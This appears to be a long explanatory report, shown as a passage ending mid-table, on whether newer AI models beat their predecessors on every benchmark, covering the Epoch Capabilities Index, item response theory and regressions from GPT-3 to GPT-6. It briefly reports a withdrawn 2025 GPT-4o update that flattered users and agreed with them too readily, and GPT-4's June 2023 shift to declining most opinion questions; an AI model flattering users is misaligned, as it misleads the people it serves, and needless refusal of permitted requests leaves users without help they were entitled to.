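Scores on two benchmarks can be highly correlated across generations of models even if, within each generation, a gain on one always comes with a loss on the other. In an invented example, three generations of three models each are tested on two benchmarks. Every model beats all the models from earlier generations on both benchmarks, but within each generation the order on one benchmark is the reverse of the order on the other. The rank correlation across all nine models is still 0.80, which is higher than Epoch AI's median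 correlation.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) used principal component analysis, a technique whose first component is the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. Across 19 models and five benchmarks, the first component captured 90% of the variance, compared with typically 40 to 60% in tests of human intelligence. The paper then checked models from the same period separately, using four benchmarks. The first component's share was 92% for eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% for seven from the next half-year, and 64% for four later ones, by which time models trained to reason at length had arrived.

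We would expect this fall if recent models differ in kind as well as in overall strength, but the last figure is almost worthless as evidence. With four models and four benchmarks, completely unrelated scores would also put more than half of the variance on the first component, on average. A narrow range of abilities can also weaken correlations by itself. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) explains that tests correlate when their range of difficulty spreads the test-takers out. If four models are about equally able, much of their order on each test is due to chance, even if all the tests measure a single ability.

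### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Epoch AI takes the correlations as grounds for summing up each model in one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Its method comes from item response theory, which researchers in education developed to compare students who had sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the central formula for the expected score of model m on benchmark b:

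expected score(m, b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b × (C_m − D_b)))

C_m is the model's capability, or ECI. D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is its slope, which sets how fast scores climb as capability rises. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

Few models have taken every benchmark, so the method relies on overlaps between the sets of benchmarks that different models have taken. Suppose one model scored 80% on benchmark A and 30% on benchmark B. B is probably harder, so another model that took only B and scored 60% is probably more capable than the first. A computer program makes all such comparisons at once and finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit the known scores. It doesn't use release dates or the amount of computing power used in training. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included.

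The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI set the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, and 150 to GPT-5.

WeirdML and ARC-AGI, two benchmarks with the same difficulty but different slopes, illustrate what the formula predicts. WeirdML consists of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI consists of abstract visual puzzles.

| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | 145.4 | 145.4 |
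| Slope | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |

For a model with an ECI of 150, the exponent for ARC-AGI is 0.21 × (150 − 145.4), or 0.966, so the predicted score is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.966)), or 0.72. Raising ECI from 145 to 150 increases the predicted score by 24 percentage points on ARC-AGI but only 10 on WeirdML.

### Why the index cannot test dominance

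Both expected scores in the table rise, and with this formula they have to. Epoch AI's fitting procedure allows only positive slopes. If C_new is greater than C_old, then

α_b × (C_new − D_b) > α_b × (C_old − D_b) for every benchmark b

and because the curve always rises, the newer model has the higher expected score on every benchmark. The same holds for single items when researchers apply the formula to those. The exact shape of the curve makes no difference, since any rising curve gives the same result.

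Because the formula gives each model one ability number and each benchmark a positive slope, it assumes that the model with the higher rating does better on every benchmark, however small its lead. An ECI score therefore isn't evidence that a newer model does everything better. If a new model wins on nine benchmarks and does far worse on a tenth, it will probably get a higher rating, and the formula will predict a win on the tenth as well and treat the actual loss as noise.

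Such reversals are easy to find in a table of scores that Epoch AI published with an earlier version of the index. OpenAI's o3, at high reasoning effort, was rated 144.25 and solved 10% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The smaller o4-mini was rated slightly lower, at 143.53, but solved 17%. A June 2025 preview of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was rated more than four points higher than GPT-5 mini at medium effort (146.24 to 141.96), but it solved 10% of the problems while GPT-5 mini solved 19%.

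Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that a single number like their index cannot fully describe a model's capabilities, and say they chose one for simplicity. They fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Its predictions explained an average of 81% of the variance on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% on those with more than 25.

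That fit is good for comparing models released years apart, but the unexplained variation matters much more between successive releases. If the newer of two models is 2 ECI points ahead, its expected lead near the middle of the scale is about 10 percentage points on ARC-AGI and 4 on WeirdML. If each model's actual score typically differs from its prediction by 5 percentage points, independently of the other's, the newer model would score lower than the older one about 7% of the time on a benchmark like ARC-AGI and about 29% of the time on one like WeirdML. Over a few dozen benchmarks, we should expect the newer model to score lower on several.

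Epoch AI also calculates separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. *Domain-specific ECI* explains that, for the first two, Epoch AI keeps the difficulties and slopes from the general index and re-estimates each model's capability using only that subject's benchmarks. A model with 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics as expected from a general score of 160. These scores can reveal a loss that the general index would hide, such as when a new release rises overall but falls in mathematics. The formula within each subject is the same, though, so it still cannot represent a model that improves at algebra and gets worse at geometry.

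### "Claudiness"

Some of the variation in scores that general capability doesn't explain is systematic. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing faults in real software, and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern.

Greg Burnham looked for such patterns in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* by running a principal component analysis on benchmarks created since 2023, using models with at least eight scores each. The first component captured about half of the variance. Its main weights were all positive and similar in size, so it is a measure of general capability, much like the ECI. Half is less than the 75% and 90% above, but the benchmarks were also more varied, including games, computer-aided design and operating a desktop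 computer.

The second component was weaker, on the borderline of what random data would produce. It had positive weights for tasks in which a model acts as an agent, such as office work and computer use, and negative weights for tests of video understanding, visual physics and the hardest mathematics. When Burnham showed the weights to a colleague, the colleague said "it's Claude", and Burnham named the component "Claudiness". The five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models, and GPT-5 and GPT-4o were among the lowest.

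Many scores were missing, so Burnham filled them in from the five most similar models, which may have strengthened any patterns already in the known scores. Still, the pattern fits both what people generally believe about Anthropic's priorities and the residuals that Ho and colleagues found for Claude on software and images.

Claudiness mostly separates companies, so it doesn't by itself show that a company's new model loses anything. If every Claude release had the same amount of Claudiness, each could still dominate the one before. Losses appear when a company changes its profile. On the top tier of FrontierMath, the first component has a weight of 0.19 and Claudiness a weight of −0.26. The predicted change between two releases is therefore

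0.19 × (gain in general capability) − 0.26 × (gain in Claudiness)

which is negative if Claudiness rises by more than about 0.73 times as much as general capability. A developer that turned sharply towards agentic work could release a model that was better overall and worse at the hardest mathematics.

### One ability or many?

Burnham offers two explanations for the large first component. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves the model at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and developers must work on each one. Scores still rise together because customers want all the abilities and developers work on all of them.

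One argument for the deep explanation is that training a program to predict ordinary web text produced better results on many language tasks than building a specialised system for each. The small gap between Epoch AI's correlations of 0.68 and 0.79 also fits this view, since separate work on mathematics and coding might be expected to produce a larger one. Model size is a plausible common cause. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) found that the dominant factor in the scores of open-weight models was largely a proxy for size. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 4,000 entries on a public leaderboard of open-weight models and found that the link between size and the general factor stayed nearly the same after adjusting for architecture, contributor and type of training.

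Past systems also offer support for the contingent explanation. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, was better than any human at Go and could do nothing else. Claude models became excellent at agentic coding without becoming exceptional at advanced mathematics, which suggests that skill in one doesn't automatically carry over to the other. Burnham finds developers' spending more persuasive than Claudiness. They invest heavily in specialised training material for particular industries, which would make little sense if general improvement brought those skills anyway. (They might still do it because training on specialised tasks improves a model generally.) Hardy and colleagues' results are also hard to reconcile with the deep explanation. A general factor alone predicted held-out answers less well than a general factor combined with a separate factor for each benchmark. After they separated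 out the general factor, gains on one benchmark as models grew could accompany declines on another.

The two explanations lead to different expectations about losses between releases. If a single deep ability has risen, true losses should be few and unrelated to one another. They should mostly come from something other than ability, such as refusing, misreading the format or stopping too early, and better prompting should often reverse them. A large loss confined to one subject, in a model that improved elsewhere, would be evidence against a single deep ability.

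In the contingent world, a new model improves at the skills its developer worked on, and its other skills can get worse. Any losses should then cluster in the neglected skills and persist under better prompting. A neglected skill could also stay the same, though. For it to decline, the new training must interfere with it, or the developer must have trained a new model from scratch and put less into that skill. Cacioli found that Qwen 3 improved overall, but that the law questions it newly got wrong outnumbered those it newly got right. This fits the contingent pattern better, although the result concerns a single pair of small models.

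Benchmark averages can't settle the matter, since they would look much the same either way. Burnham suggests finding a benchmark that measures something unusual that no developer has trained for, and checking whether scores on it track general capability. However, outsiders don't know what the models saw in training. Benchmarks also attract attention when the best models do badly on them, so the well-known examples of unusual tasks are a biased sample.

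Psychologists have argued over the same problem since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Krakauer separates the statistical fact that scores rise together from the claim that one capacity causes it. Godfrey Thomson's sampling theory, an old alternative to that claim, holds that each test draws on many small abilities and that scores correlate because tests share some of them. If this were true of language models, the truth would lie between Burnham's two worlds. Improving one small ability would raise scores on many benchmarks, and damaging one would lower them on several but not all.

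Scores on different tasks may also be becoming less likely to rise together. If the general factor mostly reflects model size, it should be strongest when progress comes from larger models. The Safety Report found that recent improvements owe more to post-training. Developers can aim post-training at particular skills, so there is less reason to expect it to raise all scores at once.

### Four abilities instead of one

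An extension of the ECI from September 2026 gives each model four ability numbers. Its motive was partly a comparison with people. Most people solve the ARC-AGI puzzles easily and do little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern, and no single scale can produce both orders. The expected score becomes

g_b + (1 − g_b) × σ(a_b1 θ_m1 + a_b2 θ_m2 + a_b3 θ_m3 + a_b4 θ_m4 − d_b)

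where σ is the S-shaped curve used above, g_b is the score from pure guessing, d_b is the difficulty, the θs are the four abilities of model m, and the a's are positive weights that set how much benchmark b depends on each.

The researchers named the axes after the benchmarks that depend most purely on them:

- fluid intelligence, from abstract and visual puzzles
- scientific knowledge and reasoning
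- agentic capabilities, from long practical tasks
- "legacy QA", from older question-answering tests

With four axes, a newer model can have a higher average ability and still score lower on some benchmarks. Suppose an older model has an ability of 1 on every axis, and a newer one has 2, 2, 2 and 0.5. The average ability rises from 1 to 1.625, so the expected score goes up on a benchmark that weights the axes equally, but it goes down on one that depends only on the last axis. To do at least as well on every benchmark the formula allows, the newer model must match or exceed the older one on all four axes, because a benchmark could depend almost entirely on any one of them. This framework suits the question much better than a single index, although it still assumes dominance within each axis.

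This analysis is not a neutral test of dominance, however. The data cover only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark, and at first, repeated runs of the program produced different sets of axes. To get a stable answer, the researchers added two assumptions. One ranks some groups of people above others, such as experts above generalists. The other is a mild expectation that each release in a family, such as the GPT flagships, improves on the one before, by more if more time has passed. Clear evidence of a decline can override this expectation, but where scores are few, the expectation largely determines the result.

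The problem is clearest on the legacy axis, because nobody has run its purest benchmarks on a model released after mid-2024. The newest models' positions on that axis therefore come mainly from the assumption. If a 2026 release appeared to lead its predecessor on all four axes, that result would partly reflect the assumption. Evidence that it trailed on one axis would be more convincing, because the scores would have had to outweigh the assumption.

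### Does item response theory suit AI models?

Item response theory developed around exams that thousands of students take. AI researchers usually have far fewer models than that and many more items, and the models fall into clusters because many are variants of one another. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) simulated test results from known true values, based on six widely used benchmarks, and checked whether four common fitting methods recovered those values. Across 18,000 simulated conditions, the traditional methods could become too slow for large benchmarks, while the faster ones could give unreliable rankings and item estimates when there were few models or their abilities did not follow a bell curve.

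These simulations are a reason to be cautious about any claim based on a small gap between two frontier models or on the estimated slope of a particular item. They don't show that the ECI's ranking is wrong, because they used answers to single items, whereas Epoch AI fits whole-benchmark scores.

Comparisons between benchmarks can also rest on few models. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared MMLU, an older test of general knowledge, with its harder successor MMLU-Pro, using the six models in the sample that had taken both. On the scale that item response theory uses, a gain on the old test corresponded to an almost equal gain on the new one (a slope of 0.98), but in plain percentages the slope was 1.31. With only six models, the comparison could reliably detect a departure from equal gains only if it were about 25% or more. Ho and colleagues also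 acknowledge that their external data mix different set-ups, which may account for some apparent gains and losses.

An ability estimate also differs from the share of correct answers. *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) points out that two equally accurate models can get different ability estimates if their errors fall on different items. On a test with four equally difficult items, two with a slope of 2 and two with a slope of 0.5, one model might get only the two steep items right and another only the two shallow ones. Both score 50%, but the standard method puts the first at +0.86 and the second at −0.86, where 0 means an even chance on each item, because steep items separate strong models from weak ones more sharply. A new release could therefore rise on an ability scale while losing as many items as it gained.

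The theory also assumes that, among models of equal ability, success on one item is unrelated to success on another. Hardy and colleagues found that leaderboard items violate this assumption. Groups of items remain correlated after controlling for the general and benchmark factors, so 100 items may provide only as much information as far fewer independent ones.

### What the benchmarks measure

The general factor depends on which tests go into the analysis. *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the non-profit research institute Ai2, analysed the answers of 100 open-weight models to more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, six of reasoning and ten of safety. Two main dimensions, general reasoning and safety, emerged without any labels. Safety would probably not have appeared as a separate dimension if the analysis had included only the six reasoning benchmarks. The ECI likewise leaves out most of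 what users might notice in a new release, such as its tone or its readiness to refuse.

Some benchmarks don't measure what their names suggest. Scores on BBQ, a test of social bias, correlated at 0.85 with general reasoning and −0.06 with safety, because its questions require a model to keep track of who did what. So a lower BBQ score from one release to the next could mean weaker reasoning rather than more prejudice.

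WMDP, a test of knowledge that could help someone make weapons, had a correlation of −0.89 with general reasoning. Ai2 counted not giving the dangerous answer as success, and models that reason better tend to know more of the answers. The ECI's formula excludes benchmarks with negative slopes like this one. Whether a more capable model "loses" on WMDP depends on whether the knowledge counts as an ability or a safety failure, and anyone testing for dominance has to decide that in advance for every item.

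Ai2's results cover models released up to March 2025, so they may not describe the newest ones. But they do show that using models' answers to individual questions improves prediction. Predictions of whether a model would get an unseen question right were correct 79% of the time when they used the separate ability estimates, compared with 70% when they used only the model's average on that benchmark. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for routinely publishing answers to individual questions, so that others can check whether a benchmark measures the intended skill or picks up formatting quirks and questions the models saw in training. Ho and colleagues had to work with averages because these answers are unavailable for many benchmarks.

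## What was gained and lost between GPT-3 and GPT-5?

Between GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-5 in August 2025, each new generation of OpenAI's models gained abilities that the previous one lacked, but most also got worse at something. In 2023 OpenAI said its top priority for new versions was making them "smarter across the board", according to CIO Dive. That comes close to promising that each version will match or beat the last one at every broad skill. OpenAI's reports are a poor check on this because they mostly compare averages. Studies that gave several releases the same test provide better evidence.

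### GPT-3 and GPT-3.5

GPT-3's main advance over GPT-2 was that it could learn a task from examples in the prompt. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) calls this few-shot learning. The user typically supplies ten to a hundred worked examples, and the model's weights stay the same. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering about a passage, GPT-2 had scored 55 out of 100. GPT-3 scored 81.5 without examples and 85.0 with several. It could also do three-digit arithmetic, unscramble words and use an invented word after reading its definition once.

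It is hard to tell whether GPT-2 could do anything that GPT-3 couldn't, because Brown and colleagues mainly compared GPT-3 with specialised systems, each trained on thousands of examples of one task. GPT-3 sometimes matched these systems, but it did poorly on some reading-comprehension tests and on judging whether one sentence follows from another.

OpenAI released the GPT-3.5 series of models in 2022 and early 2023, and one of them powered the first version of ChatGPT. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested six models from the two series on 21 datasets covering nine language tasks. The later models were better at following instructions. When the researchers removed the word "Answer" from the end of their prompts, the original GPT-3 often failed to produce a usable answer, while its successors could work from an ordinary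 request.

Some of this training made models worse at particular tasks, such as judging whether a laptop review praised or criticised a feature like the screen. With three worked examples in the prompt, code-davinci-002, the base model of the GPT-3.5 series, got 97% right. OpenAI trained it further on good responses to instructions to make text-davinci-002, which got 85%. Ye and colleagues tested the base model on only 100 reviews and its successor on about 330, but the 12-point gap is still too large to attribute to chance.

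The next model, text-davinci-003, added reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. It did about as well as text-davinci-002 on most of the tasks and worse on two. The chat model that followed, gpt-3.5-turbo, cost a tenth as much as text-davinci-003 and did about as well on most tasks, but worse on three, including reading comprehension. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) had already reported that reinforcement learning from human feedback made GPT-3 worse at some reading tests and at translating French into English.

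### GPT-4's exam results

GPT-4 came out in March 2023. It could take images as input as well as text, and it did far better than GPT-3.5 on many exams designed for people. OpenAI's technical report placed it around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, where GPT-3.5 had been around the bottom 10%. But the same report contains several exams on which GPT-4 did no better:

| Exam | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
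|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam (out of 400) | 213 | 298 |
| AP Calculus BC (1 to 5) | 1 | 4 |
| US biology olympiad semifinal (out of 150) | 43 | 87 |
| AMC 12 mathematics contest (out of 150) | 30 | 60 |
| AP English Language (1 to 5) | 2 | 2 |
| AP English Literature (1 to 5) | 2 | 2 |
| GRE Writing (out of 6) | 4 | 4 |
| AMC 10 mathematics contest (out of 150) | 36 | 30 |

AP exams are for American secondary-school students taking university-level courses, and the GRE is for applicants to graduate school. Three of the four exams without a gain test writing or literature. The fourth, the AMC 10, has 25 multiple-choice questions worth six points each, so GPT-4 scored lower by the value of one question. Its score of 30 is also what random guessing among the five options would average. The result is therefore not evidence that GPT-4 was worse at mathematics than its predecessor, especially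 since it scored twice as high on the harder AMC 12.

OpenAI also reported that GPT-4 became less well calibrated during its development. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. On part of the MMLU test of general knowledge, the average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.7 percentage points before post-training to 7.4 points afterwards.

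This compares two stages of one model. GPT-3.5 users never had access to the better-calibrated stage, so they did not lose it. Calibration seems to have improved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), answers that GPT-4 gave an average probability of 96% were right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5 answers with a similar probability were right only 55% of the time.

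### The 2023 dispute over GPT-4

By the summer of 2023, many users believed that GPT-4 had become worse since March. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) tested this in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* by comparing snapshots from March and June. In the first version of the paper, they asked each snapshot whether 500 numbers were prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while GPT-3.5's rose by nearly 80 percentage points. According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, some headlines asked whether ChatGPT was "getting dumber", and others reported that it was. Zou warned that it was very hard to tell in general whether either model was getting better or worse.

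Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, soon pointed out a flaw in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* All 500 numbers in its test were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would get full marks. They tested the same snapshots on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers, each the product of two primes larger than 30. The March version of GPT-4 nearly always called these prime, and the June version nearly always called them composite. They argued that both versions were guessing and that only the usual guess had changed. The March version listed the possible divisors but answered without dividing by any of them.

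Chen and colleagues revised their test to include 500 composites drawn at random from between 1,000 and 20,000. On the revised test, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The June version of GPT-4 still called almost every number composite, which gives a score near 50% when half the numbers are primes and half are composites.

A very simple rule, rather than a real skill, could account for the March score of 84%. About 67% of the composites in that range are even or end in 5. A model that called those composite and everything else prime would get all the primes and 67% of the composites right, or 84% overall. This doesn't prove that GPT-4 followed such a rule, but it would explain how the March version could do well on random composites and fail on the ones that Narayanan and Kapoor chose, which have no small divisors.

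A second test in the revised paper is harder to explain by guessing. A number is "happy" if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits ends in 1, as with 13 (1 + 9 = 10, then 1 + 0 = 1). The researchers asked 500 times how many happy numbers lay in a short interval. They compared prompts with and without an instruction to reason step by step:

| GPT-4's accuracy | March 2023 | June 2023 |
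|---|---|---|
| Primes, without the instruction | 59.6% | 51.0% |
| Primes, with the instruction | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Happy numbers, without the instruction | 27.0% | 32.0% |
| Happy numbers, with the instruction | 83.6% | 35.2% |

Without an instruction to show its working, the June version of GPT-4 was slightly better than the March version at counting happy numbers. With the instruction, the March version wrote out its working, averaging more than 2,000 characters, and got most answers right, while the June version did not and replied in about ten characters. Most of the loss therefore came from GPT-4 no longer showing its working when instructed, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that its behaviour had changed but its capability had not.

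Their general argument is that a chatbot acquires its capabilities in the long, expensive first stage of training, which a company doesn't repeat for an update. The cheaper fine-tuning that follows can bring out a capability or suppress it. This makes a loss of capability within three months unlikely but doesn't rule it out, because fine-tuning changes the same weights that hold the capability. The direct test would have been to find a prompt that made the June version write out its steps and then score it again, but neither side reported doing this.

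The programming test had a clearer outcome. On 50 easy problems, 52% of the answers from GPT-4's March version ran and passed the tests without editing. Only 10% of the June version's did, because it wrapped its code in formatting marks. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the paper's first draft never checked whether the code itself was correct. When Chen and colleagues removed the extra text for the revised paper, the June version's score rose to 70%, while March's stayed at 52%. GPT-4's coding ability had probably improved, although 50 problems is a small sample. A company whose software ran the answers directly would still have seen most of them fail.

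Formatting could also make an update look better than it was. GPT-4's score on questions it had to answer by searching Wikipedia through connecting software rose from 1.2% for the March version to 37.8% after the update. In at least one case, the March version had found the right answer, but the software could not read it.

Other changes were in the model's willingness to answer. GPT-4 answered 97.6% of opinion-survey questions in March but only 22.1% in June, when it usually declined, saying it had no opinions. On a medical licensing exam, its accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.4%, and 12.2% of its answers changed. Some of those changes may be noise, since two runs of the same GPT-3.5 snapshot on the opinion survey gave different answers to 3 to 7% of questions.

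Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that changes in behaviour like these can hurt users as much as a loss of capability.

### GPT-4o and GPT-4.5

GPT-4o, released in May 2024, handles text, images and sound in a single network. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) gives its average response time to speech as 320 milliseconds, about as fast as a person in conversation. Afridi and colleagues see GPT-4o as a different kind of product because speech and real-time conversation became central to it. OpenAI claimed better results in vision, audio and languages other than English, at half the price of GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4. On English text and code, it claimed only to match GPT-4 Turbo. Even if these claims are right, GPT-4o does not strictly dominate GPT-4, because it lost some of GPT-4's factual knowledge.

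GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, was OpenAI's largest model at the time. OpenAI reported that it correctly answered 62.5% of the short factual questions in a test called SimpleQA, compared with 38.2% for GPT-4o. But it cost 30 times as much as GPT-4o per input token, and it did not work with ChatGPT's voice mode at launch. It scored about 37% on a demanding mathematics contest, while OpenAI's much smaller o3-mini, which was trained to reason at length before answering, scored about 87%. OpenAI was therefore selling two lines of models, and neither was better than the other at everything.

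GPT-5 combined the two lines in August 2025, so ordinary ChatGPT users got a model that could work through a hard problem before replying. Studies that include both GPT-5 and earlier releases show how much the task affects whether the newer model does better.

### Business cases: a gain at every step

*Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the case studies used in business school teaching. Each case describes a company's situation and comes with a reference solution for the instructor. The researchers turned 238 cases into 615 questions and each solution into a checklist. A model read the whole case and wrote an answer, and a separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked off the points that the answer covered.

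GPT-4 Turbo's answers covered an average of 63.9% of the points, compared with 80.7% for GPT-4.1 (from April 2025), 84.9% for GPT-5 and 87.2% for GPT-5.4. The share of answers that covered every point rose from 13.2% for GPT-4 Turbo to 47.6% for GPT-5.4.

GPT-5.4, the newest model tested, outscored GPT-4 Turbo, the oldest, on every part of the test that the researchers looked at. It scored 29.0 points higher on questions involving numbers and 20.8 points higher on the rest. It gained ten points or more in all twelve business disciplines with at least 15 questions, so it did better on all twelve tasks if each discipline counts as one.

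The recent gains are much smaller. The share of complete answers rose by 1.1 points from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, but the 95% interval for GPT-5.4 alone extends nearly four points either way. A newer and larger model does not always score higher on this test. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88.0%, while the older and smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 88.4%.

The grading makes losses on individual questions hard to find. When three AI judges ranked the answers of three models, they agreed on the overall ranking but gave identical rankings on only 35% of the questions. False statements about anything not on the checklist also don't affect the score, so a newer model could cover more points and still make more mistakes. The automatic scores were compared with human grading on only ten answers, each marked by three people, and the correlation was 0.54.

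### Hardware design: a loss that later releases recovered

Engineers describe a computer chip in a language such as Verilog, and a program then translates the description into logic gates. In *Synthesis-in-the-Loop Evaluation of LLMs for RTL Generation* (2026), Fu, Karri and colleagues gave 32 models 202 Verilog design tasks, with five tries at each. A design that contained an error, could not become gates or did the wrong thing scored zero. For a working design, the score depended on how it compared with an expert's:

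cost = 0.5 × (area / expert's area) + 0.5 × (delay / expert's delay) + 0.1 × (extra warnings)

score = 100 / cost, up to a maximum of 100

A working circuit that takes up 20% more area than the expert's and is 30% slower, with no extra warnings, has a cost of 1.25 and scores 80. Harder tasks count for more in the average. The table gives the results for successive OpenAI models, with the score based on the best of five tries:

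| Model | Tasks solved at least once (weighted) | Best-of-five score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.2% | 68.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 66.7% | 62.8 |
| GPT-5 | 48.2% | 50.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 77.0% | 73.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.7% | 72.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.8% | 74.7 |

GPT-5's best-of-five score was 17.5 points lower than GPT-4o's, and GPT-5.1 more than made up the loss. GPT-5 had five tries at every task, so a single unlucky answer can't explain the gap. The single-try average was also lower, at 35.3 for GPT-5 and 50.2 for GPT-4o. From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, the best-of-five score fell from 73.5 to 72.2, while the single-try average rose from 60.5 to 63.1.

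GPT-5 probably knew at least as much about circuits as GPT-4o. It scored somewhat lower in several categories, such as 80 against 91 for arithmetic circuits, but far lower in only one. On tasks that require working out a circuit from a record of its signals, GPT-5 scored 8 and GPT-4o scored 74. Such a narrow failure suggests that something went wrong with how GPT-5 handled those prompts. GPT-5 Pro, a version that uses much more computation on each answer, scored 80.5 overall. Fu and colleagues infer that refinements in post-training caused the later recovery.

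The tests used each model's default settings and a single prompt per task, and the models could not see error messages and try again. The results show a large loss in default performance, but GPT-5 might have closed much of the gap with different prompts or a chance to correct its work. The tasks are also public, so some models may have seen solutions during training.

### Restraint in giving advice

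Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) at the company Cylingo tested how a model responds when somebody is upset and wants to talk. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, they ran three-turn conversations about grief, loneliness, relationships and similar troubles, with GPT-5.5 playing the user. An AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the replies from 1 to 10 on nine qualities, including restraint in giving advice, which means listening without rushing to solve the problem.

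From GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, the score for restraint fell by 2.44 points over 26 shared scenarios (95% interval 1.67 to 3.17). This was by far the largest fall among 26 transitions between successive generations in eight model families. The average over all nine qualities fell by only 0.32, largely because a 2.44-point loss on one of nine scores lowers their average by just 0.27.

Huang and colleagues then told GPT-5 to reflect and validate the user's feelings, and to give advice only if asked. Its restraint score rose by 3.46 points to 9.32, higher than GPT-4.1's score without the instruction. The rise was smaller, at 1.67 and 1.50 points, when scored by two judge models from other companies. The researchers conclude that training had suppressed the ability without removing it. GPT-5.4 later regained 1.71 points without the instruction.

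That conclusion depends on how the ability is defined. If it means listening without giving advice, GPT-5 clearly had it. But restraint also involves recognising when advice is unwelcome, and with the instruction, GPT-5 didn't have to make that judgement. A further test could keep the same instruction but use scenarios in which some users want advice and others don't, to see whether GPT-5 could still tell them apart.

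It is also uncertain how well the scores match what people want. On real support conversations, the AI judges' scores had a correlation of only about 0.40 with the participants' own ratings, and a stricter measure of agreement gave 0.15. That scores fell looks more certain than how far they fell, because they also dropped, by between 1.38 and 2.22 points, when models from three other families played the user.

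### The protest over GPT-4o

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. Many users protested, some because they found GPT-4o's tone warmer and others because they had built their working habits around it. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

By default, GPT-5 was worse than GPT-4o for users who wanted GPT-4o's company or writing style. If pleasing a particular user counts as a task, then GPT-5 was not at least as good as GPT-4o at every task users care about. These users' preferences are evidence of a difference in behaviour that mathematics and coding benchmarks would not have revealed.

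The protests are much weaker evidence about capability. GPT-5 may have been able to write in GPT-4o's style when asked, just as it could hold back advice. First impressions were also unreliable, because the router that chose between GPT-5's fast and slow models broke down for part of the launch period, which made the system seem less capable than it was. The protesters were not a random sample of users, and they knew which model they were talking to.

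People can also prefer a model for qualities that are bad for them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. Users in a small trial before the release had seemed to like the update. A fairer comparison of GPT-4o and GPT-5 would show people unlabeled replies from both, include replies from GPT-5 when instructed to match GPT-4o's tone, and ask people some weeks later whether the advice had helped.

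## Do the releases from GPT-5.5 to the GPT-6 family beat their predecessors on every task?

No, each newer model that outsiders have closely compared with its predecessor did worse on at least one task. The newer models do usually score higher on average, and in OpenAI's launch table GPT-6 Astra beats GPT-5.6 Sol on every benchmark that lists scores for both.

The clearest evidence comes from GPT-5.6 Sol, which got slightly fewer answers right than GPT-5.5 on the items that Xu and Wu used. OpenAI introduced Sol as "a step function better than GPT-5.5", a description that the blogger thezvi, in *GPT-5.6*, thought accurate.

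### Three releases, 900 items, 50 answers each

Between 30 July and 13 August 2026, Xu and Wu collected 135,000 answers from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They used 500 graduate-level questions from many disciplines in SuperGPQA, 100 olympiad mathematics problems from the hard part of Omni-MATH, and 300 items from IFBench, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions about its answer. Each model answered each item 50 times at medium reasoning effort.

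Xu and Wu counted an item as improved or worse only if the change in its pass rate was statistically significant and at least 20 points. An item is "undecided" if 50 tries could neither establish such a change nor rule one out.

| Step | Benchmark | Change in average (points) | Improved | Worse | Undecided |
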